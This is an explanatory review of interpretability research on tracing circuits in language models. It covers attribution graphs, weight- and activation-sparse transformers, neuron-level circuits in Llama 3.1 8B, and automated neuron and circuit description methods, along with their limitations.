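In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source version of the method, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had developed during a fellowship there. The library, circuit-tracer, covers the stages after transcoder training: computing a graph, viewing and labelling it, and intervening on the model. It supports models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Hanna and colleagues provide transcoders for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A user needs only one prompt, whereas earlier libraries required a dataset and a metric. For smaller models, anyone can create graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

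This makes results obtained on a private model easier to check, as the Gemma version of the Dallas experiment shows, but the method still has limits. Hanna and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to combine graphs for many prompts into one account of a task, and that labelling and grouping features still takes a lot of manual work. In a review on Neuronpedia, several researchers argue that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and that the field should now use them more. That can be true even with a success rate of one in four if researchers can tell which graphs to trust, and they need interventions to do that.

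Researchers also began to extend the graphs to attention. A head computes its attention weights from scores that compare queries with keys. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, each score is a sum over pairs of features:

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × aⱼ × wᵢⱼ

where *i* runs over the features at the query's position, *j* over those at the key's position, and wᵢⱼ is a weight specific to the attention head. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues proposed such a decomposition but warned that the number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also share one function, in which case studying them separately could be misleading. Kamath and colleagues returned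 to the problem later in 2025 and, according to Hanna and colleagues, added SAEs for attention or the residual stream. As of November 2025, circuit-tracer did not yet include this.

The compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders remains a reason to look for alternatives. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B. In their tests, cross-layer transcoders gave better graphs than ordinary transcoders, and both did much better than neurons with weak activations set to zero. The researchers still expected graphs made from raw neurons to yield plenty of insights.

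## Circuits built from raw neurons, 2025–2026

Learned features are easier to label than neurons, but they require a second training run and leave part of every activation unexplained. From late 2025, researchers returned to studying neurons directly. Some of them trained language models whose neurons have few connections or are rarely active, which makes each neuron less likely to have several meanings. Others kept ordinary models and argued that earlier studies had analyzed the wrong values inside the MLP layer.

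### Training with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI, giving each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually during the first half of training, and by the end about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero.

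The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, one coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes, or one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. A neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to one coordinate makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

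To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes switched on

where λ sets the price of a node. A node that is off keeps its average activation over the training data. They aimed for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

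1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One produces a signal that is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other produces a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head takes its key from the first signal and its value from the second.
3. At the last position, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever it stands.
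4. The head copies the second signal to the last position, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

Unlike the name circuit in GPT-2 small, this account includes the neurons, the attention and the connections between them. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could eventually read such a circuit from the weights without first choosing a task. Two other circuits that they studied by hand were less tidy. One counts how deeply a list is nested, and its six main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

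The description of the nesting circuit led to a correct prediction that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. In this circuit, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect nested lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, the same as one among 20. The intact model made the predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

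### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. This comparison may overstate the difference for neurons, because it also counts residual stream coordinates, which have no special role in a dense model. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

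Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

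They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and each concerns one hand-picked node.

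A more basic question is whether the model relies on these small circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But the search also found circuits for a task that nobody had reason to expect the model to perform, in which "is" has to follow a sentence about a man and "when" has to follow one about a woman. The search created this behaviour by removing the right nodes. The remaining circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

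Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". All the prompts used for the search paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. Many of the circuits seem to have done this, because they almost always failed when both names were the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have used another method.

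Drori mostly replaced activations with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results therefore don't refute any particular circuit from Gao and colleagues, and the prediction about long lists is good evidence for the nesting circuit. But the results do show that a small circuit with a low loss isn't necessarily faithful. Drori attributes this to the search for circuits rather than the sparse training.

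### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single MLP weights instead of searching for a circuit. They asked whether a short description can identify where in ordinary text a weight matters. They removed one weight, found the token positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 descriptions written as short programs. A program might check, for example, whether the current token is a verb of speech.

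To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.002. The recovery is then 0.8. A second test restored the weight only where the description did not apply, which should recover little. If that leaves an increase of 0.009, the recovery is 0.1. The score is the lower of the first recovery and 1 minus the second, here 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions, which excludes descriptions that score well by covering nearly everything.

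On new text, descriptions passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 10% of those in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but the large majority of nonzero weights still have no adequate description. Even a description that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

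Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and restricted the neurons instead. Each MLP layer computes

output = W₂ × TopK(ReLU(W₁**h**))

where TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the others to zero. In their main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which 8 can be active at a token position. The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

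Its neurons are much easier to describe than those of dense models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active on other passages. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss, 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 50% for random guessing.

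The main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons accounts for most of this probability. Some neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger or a named character, and later ones promote verbs in general or "eat" in particular. When the researchers set every other neuron to zero, the probability of "eat" was 95% of its original value, and when they set only these 11 to zero, it was 20%. When they multiplied the hunger neuron's activation by −5, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

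They then tried 15 more prompts, allowing up to 50 neurons for each. For 14 prompts, a circuit within this limit preserved at least 95% of the probability, and the median size across all successful circuits was 12. Removing the circuits gave less consistent results. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left 91% of it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that other pathways support the same word. Even with 20 neurons per circuit, removing the circuit left more than a fifth of the original probability for 5 of the 16 prompts.

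As a control, removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This is a weak comparison, because an average neuron in this model is active at fewer than one position in 1,000, so most random sets contain no active neurons. The search also added neurons until the scores were good enough, so it may have the problem that Drori found.

This kind of sparsity seems to require a smaller increase in model size. For the models tested, the researchers estimate that widening the MLP layers by a factor of about 2.3 makes up for reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8. But all the models are very small by current standards, and the researchers say theirs is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

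The model's true units are known, so researchers can also use it to check learned features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, setting the total number of features and the number of active features to their correct values. They compared each neuron's output weights with those of the closest learned feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder. Researchers studying an ordinary model don't know the correct numbers, so they should not expect a closer match.

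### Measuring inside the MLP layer

Neither kind of sparse model helps much with the dense models that people already use. Arora and colleagues argued that, for dense models, part of the problem was how researchers had defined a neuron. When researchers had compared neurons with learned features, they had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after multiplication by W₂, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues proposed using the activations just before that multiplication, which are neurons in the usual sense.

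The difference between neurons and output coordinates matters because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the coordinates lack. Each neuron adds a vector to the output that is usually nonzero in every coordinate. A circuit of neurons therefore needs only one node to include a neuron that detects a plural subject, while a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands.

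Arora and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using the four types of sentence from Marks and colleagues' study of verb agreement. For each type, they took 300 pairs of sentences differing in whether the subject is singular or plural. They scored every unit on these pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. They repeated this for each kind of unit, including features from existing sparse autoencoders for the same model.

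With integrated gradients as the score, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar quality, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which alters the backward pass to treat nonlinear operations as linear, closed that gap. About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

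Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs when the researchers scored the neurons without the altered sentence in each pair, so the result doesn't depend on carefully matched sentences. The neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller on Gemma 2 2B and substantially smaller on Gemma 2 9B. On the 2B model, the researchers also tried autoencoders with four times as many features, which made little difference to circuit size.

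These figures describe sets of neurons, not the connections between them, and in a dense model even a short list of neurons can have far too many connections to read. When Arora and colleagues tested the connections on the same task, they still needed about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to keep over 80% of the behaviour. The circuit for closing strings in a weight-sparse model has nine edges. The tasks differ, but no plausible difference between them explains a factor of 10,000.

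### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's state-capital study, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of cross-layer transcoders. They wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. The circuit included every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

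Unlike the logit difference, this rule admits any neuron that raises all five candidates equally, even though it does nothing to favour "Austin", and excludes any neuron that works by lowering the sum.

For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons. The researchers then picked out 23 whose automatically written labels seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match those in Anthropic's study. To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely answer:

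| Group | Neurons | What the labels mention | Did the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital", in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | The word "state" and related meanings; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts in which a capital is about to be named | Yes |
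| Say Austin | 3 | Among others, words ending in "un" | Yes |

The changes fit the groups' supposed roles, except for the "State" group. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. The model may not need the "State" group, since "capital" and "Dallas" together may already suggest Austin. Or the neurons that matter for this step may be among the 234 that the researchers set aside. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

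The strongest evidence comes from a single neuron in layer 23, the highest-scoring member of the "Say a capital" group. Its label describes the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, at least one value changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had computed the state and that the neuron helps turn a state into its capital. The changes in activation were much smaller than those in the transcoder experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where researchers set features to ten times their usual activation.

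An experiment on addition gave a similar result with a better control. Arora and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depend on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. The best neuron for the digit 1 separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly. They then searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. They found none for 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic, so the method doesn't simply find whatever the researchers look for. Nikankin and colleagues had already reported such last-digit neurons, and the new result shows that these neurons contribute to the model's answer.

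### Neurons compared with learned features

The main advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model. A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error, so it needs no error nodes, where a path can end unexplained. Neurons also require no extra training or memory, so researchers can compare a model at different points in its training without fitting new features each time.

This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues, who got much better graphs from cross-layer transcoders than from neurons. But Arora and colleagues point out that the neurons in that comparison were selected by the size of their activations, so it doesn't show how neurons selected by attribution would have done. The new experiments compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with transcoders on the same task. Nobody has yet settled whether neurons or transcoders give better circuits.

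Circuit size is also a poor measure of whether a person can understand the parts. Two hundred neurons may account for verb agreement while each also does several other things. Many of the automatic labels for Llama's neurons don't describe their roles well. One neuron that matters for verb agreement responds to plural subjects in English, but its label mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts". The label of the neuron for sums ending in 1 refers to the word "and" in lists. In both cases the researchers found the neuron's role by looking at examples or attribution scores.

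The state-capital circuit also depends on two manual choices. First, the researchers excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced, at many token positions. They reasoned that a neuron that is always active carries no information about a particular task. Such a neuron may still supply a constant that later units rely on, so a full account of the computation would have to include it. Second, they already knew the six categories from the earlier study when they chose the 23 neurons by their labels. This makes the match between the two models less surprising, and the steering results are better evidence for the groups than the labels are.

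The faithfulness scores may also be misleading, because the errors from ablating thousands of units at once may happen to cancel and leave the right answer. In a discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on decomposing weights suspected that the recent work on neurons shares this weakness with the pruned circuits, but had not checked. The risk is lower for Arora and colleagues, who rank neurons by attribution, than for Gao and colleagues, who train the selection to produce a good score. Arora and colleagues also report completeness, which such cancellation would not improve. Ablating random subsets of the excluded neurons, instead of all of them together, would test for cancellation directly.

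Finally, the tasks are simple. Choosing between "is" and "are" involves two known answers and a few sentence patterns, and the 40 test pairs follow the same patterns as the 300 used to find the neurons. The questions about capitals also share one form. A longer answer would presumably involve more neurons, and 257 neurons for a single word are already more than a person can easily interpret. Arora and colleagues name this difficulty as the main limitation. They call for better labels and a principled way to group neurons, which they later automated in a second paper.

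## Describing and grouping units by machine, 2023–2026

To explain why a model answered "Austin" from a list of 257 neurons, someone has to work out what each neuron does and sort the neurons into groups that a reader can follow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that this takes a researcher one to two hours per attribution graph, which is too slow for studying thousands of them. From 2023 on, researchers tried to hand both tasks to language models, first for single neurons and later for whole circuits.

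### One model describes and another predicts

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 as both "explainer" and "simulator":

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and collect the 20 that activate a neuron most.
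2. Show the explainer these texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give the simulator the description and some text without activations. It predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the description's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and a score near 0 means the description doesn't help predict them. Most neurons are active so rarely that a few random texts might not activate them at all, so the usual test set combines random texts with ones that activate the neuron strongly.

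The method produced a description for each of the model's 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short post with the same title as the paper, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, point out that scores were also lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger subject models. This decline is discouraging because the method was meant to make large models understandable.

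The low scores may be due to the neurons as much as to GPT-4, since no short description fits a neuron with many unrelated meanings. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching layer 10 for directions in activation space that are easy to describe. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the result shows that easily described directions exist without showing that the model uses them.

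### What a high score leaves out

A description can be too broad, which lowers its precision (the share of the text it covers that activates the unit), or too narrow, which lowers its recall (the share of activating text that it covers). EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that out of 100 uses of "stop", 6 follow "don't" and 4 follow "won't". The description "the word stop" covers all 10 activating uses, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 10% because it also covers the other 90. The description "stop after don't" has a precision of 100%, but it misses the 4 uses after "won't", so its recall is 60%.

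The correlation score does little to penalise the broad description, because random texts seldom contain the cases that would expose it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, illustrate this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The test set contains five random texts, so if one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five does is

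1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The wrong label can therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

To measure how often GPT-4's 2023 descriptions of neurons were wrong, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write words and phrases that fit each description, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. The average precision was 0.64. One neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, was inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and checked whether the description covered it. The average recall was 0.50, so even these high-scoring descriptions missed half of the activating text on average, probably because GPT-4 had seen only the strongest activations.

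Asking people to judge the labels doesn't solve this problem if they see the same examples. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most such studies only test whether a description matches the inputs that activate the neuron most. They don't cover weaker activations or test whether other inputs that fit the description also activate the neuron.

None of these tests shows whether the neuron affects the model's answer. Bills and colleagues had defined a stricter score that does. It inserts the simulator's predictions into the subject model in place of the true activations and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

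ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average activation)

If substituting the average activation changes the probabilities by 0.010 and substituting the predicted activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This score takes far more compute to calculate than the correlation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

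Huang and colleagues found weaker support for GPT-4's neuron labels. In prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values from a prompt about another year. If the neurons represent the year, the answer should change accordingly. On most of their tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, so the layers did contain neurons that affected the answer, but the labels failed to identify them.

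The labels were also worded imprecisely. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. Later work took this approach, using short programs to describe single weights in sparse transformers.

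### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Activations in this model can be negative, so the team wrote separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations. For example, one neuron is positive on text about the eastern parts of places and negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

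The main improvement on the 2023 method was to generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the highest-scoring one. For one neuron, four of five candidates scored 0.28 or less, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. The remaining candidate, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Scoring is a good way to reject vague descriptions, which can sound plausible for almost any neuron.

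Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly from a description, because scoring 25 candidates for every neuron with a large simulator would have been too expensive. They also trained GPT-4o mini on the best descriptions from an earlier round, so it needed fewer attempts. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The simulator had been trained on similar automatic descriptions, which could favour them, so the researchers repeated the test with a simulator without that training. The automatic descriptions then scored 0.38 and the human expert's 0.34.

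This is good evidence that automatic descriptions can match careful human work on this measure. It doesn't show that the model understands the neurons better than the expert, because the expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron while the model had 25 attempts. The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 shows how much a score depends on the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between phrases and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise. The score of 0.61 can't be compared directly with the 2023 average of 0.15, which comes from a different model, simulator and set of texts.

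The researchers scored the descriptions mostly on the strongest activations, but found that the behaviours they wanted to explain sometimes depended on weaker ones. They also found neurons with labels about the Bible that were active on unrelated text.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description suits a polysemantic neuron badly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, give each neuron a set of descriptions instead:

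1. GPT-4o writes several broad descriptions from the texts that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4o splits them into sentences that each state one condition.
3. An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings.
4. GPT-4o rewrites one sentence from each group up to five times. Each time it proposes eight versions, and the method keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

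Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The rewriting step raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some improvement is expected because the step keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates.

The number of meanings is less reliable, because the method clusters GPT-4o's descriptions rather than the texts or activations. If GPT-4o describes one pattern in several ways, the pattern may count as several meanings. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama, three of the six final descriptions overlap heavily: the "#" that begins a comment in Python, isolated symbols such as "#", and the start of a line with a comment. An early draft also mentioned words such as "calculate", but the final list left them out.

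Another neuron in that layer has separate descriptions for the town name "Rolla", for towns known for an institution, and for towns anywhere in the world. Each description largely covers the one before it, so the three describe one meaning at different levels of generality. Choi and colleagues' method gave the same neuron a single description that arguably explains more. It listed eight American towns, including Rolla, and mentioned their universities.

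### ADAG: from neurons to a described circuit

A neuron's general label may say little about its role on a particular prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, published in April 2026, therefore automated the description of whole circuits. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Trace the circuit, using the same method as in their earlier study of Llama's neurons.
2. Record what drives each neuron on each prompt and which answers it promotes.
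3. Cluster neurons with similar records into supernodes.
4. Have language models describe each supernode, and score the descriptions with a simulator.

The record from step 2 is the neuron's "attribution profile". It consists of two lists. For a neuron with activation *a*, prompt tokens with vectors **x**ᵢ and possible next tokens *j*:

input profile: **x**ᵢ · ∂*a*/∂**x**ᵢ for each prompt token *i*

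output profile: *a* × ∂logitⱼ/∂*a* for each candidate answer *j*

The input profile estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each answer's logit.

### Why nearby text can mislead

Researchers usually label a unit by highlighting the tokens on which it is active and listing the tokens it most directly promotes. Both concern the position where the unit is active, but attention heads may have brought in information from much earlier in the text. For example, a neuron might be active on the colon of "Answer:" because "Dallas" appeared a sentence before, but it would look like a neuron for colons in a set of highlighted examples.

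Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the input. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of the attribution only in the first three layers. Outputs had the opposite pattern. In the earliest layer, the neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position more than half the time, so its effect would not show up in the tokens it immediately promotes.

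Profiles are also incomplete in later layers, where most of the attribution goes to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The researchers leave this token out and suspect that its attribution is a side effect of how attention works. If they are right, leaving it out makes the profiles clearer, but late-layer profiles still cover less than half of the attribution.

### Measuring whether two neurons are similar

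To compare two neurons, ADAG takes every prompt on which both are in the circuit. It computes the cosine similarity *A* of their input profiles and the cosine similarity *B* of their output profiles, replaces negative values with 0, and takes the harmonic mean. The final similarity is the average over those prompts:

S = (1/*n*) × Σ 2*A*⁺*B*⁺ / (*A*⁺ + *B*⁺)

where *n* is the number of prompts, the sum runs over them, and ⁺ means that negative values count as 0.

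Suppose that on one prompt the input profiles for "capital" and "Dallas" are (0, 1) and (3, 4), and the output profiles for "Austin" and "Texas" are (1, 0) and (3, 4). The similarities are 4/5 = 0.8 for the inputs and 3/5 = 0.6 for the outputs, so the harmonic mean is

2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69

On another prompt, the input similarity is 0.9 but the output similarity is −0.5. This prompt contributes 0, so the neurons' overall similarity is (0.69 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.34. An ordinary average of 0.9 and −0.5 would have given 0.2 for this prompt, even though the neurons push the answer in opposite directions. If such neurons were grouped together, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher changed the whole group.

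Spectral clustering then treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand. With 64 groups on the state-capital questions, almost no pairs of units within a group had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with about 10% for a standard clustering method. The groups were fairly even in size but not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, distinct groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19.

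### Comparison with human descriptions

To test the descriptions separately from the clustering, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question. An expert and the language models each described what drives a group and which answers it promotes. Simulators then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the group's profiles:

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
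|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The models matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs. But the comparison favours the models. Only one person took part, and the models' figures are the best of 20 attempts, selected by the score the table reports. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was also both the explainer and the simulator, and it may work better with its own wording than with a person's.

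A high score also doesn't mean that a group matters. The model's description of the "State" group's inputs scored 0.981, the highest in that column, yet "State" was the only group in the earlier steering experiment that never changed the model's top answer.

The full pipeline, with automatic groups, gave more convincing results on the Dallas question. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Without the group "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Both effects fit the labels and roughly match the earlier results from groups chosen by hand. Most of the other groups had little effect by themselves.

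### Grouping from descriptions alone

Patel and colleagues asked how much of this process is necessary, and built a pipeline without profiles or a clustering algorithm. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature in an attribution graph, using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then uses the descriptions to group the features in three passes. The first pass proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features, the second assigns the remaining features to those supernodes or leaves them out, and the third merges, renames or drops groups. Processing a graph with about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 costs 61 cents.

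They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for *circuit-tracer*, on Gemma 2 2B with transcoders. One test gave a language model the description of a supernode and asked it to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. The other asked it to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the supernode.

| Grouping | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
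| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups' large lead in picking features is probably misleading. GPT-5 mini formed the groups by reading feature descriptions, and in the test it matched feature descriptions to groups. The wrong options also came from features left out of the groups, many of them because they seemed irrelevant. The automatic and human groups were about equally good in the test with texts, which is closer to the original evidence.

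Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. Of the graphs for the other three prompts, two contained a relevant feature that the pipeline missed, and one contained none.

GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the model's likeliest answers while it names the groups, and it presumably knows that Dallas is in Texas. It could label a loosely related group "Texas" because the answer seems to require that step. The instructions guard against this by requiring names to come from the feature descriptions. The steering results are stronger evidence, since suppressing the intermediate groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activation raised it. One could also test for the bias directly by pairing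 the features from the Dallas graph with a prompt about Oakland and checking whether the pipeline still labels a group "Texas".

The low cost lets researchers search for mechanisms that nobody has proposed. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They reviewed the top 10 and judged two interesting. In one, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage never mentions water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. It may instead associate the phrase "follow the North" with rivers, and only an intervention could distinguish these explanations. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so we don't know how many interesting ones the search missed.

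The pipeline is simple, but it ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about. GPT-5 mini is also instructed to leave grammatical patterns ungrouped in nearly all cases. This makes most graphs easier to read, but one of the 15 test prompts is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model continues with "are" because of grammar.

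### Labels that contradict the effects

Short labels can hide how uncertain the underlying descriptions are. ADAG has another model condense two longer descriptions into a label of one to three words. The input description for the group labeled "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" among its examples. Labels also vary within the paper, where one group is called "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another.

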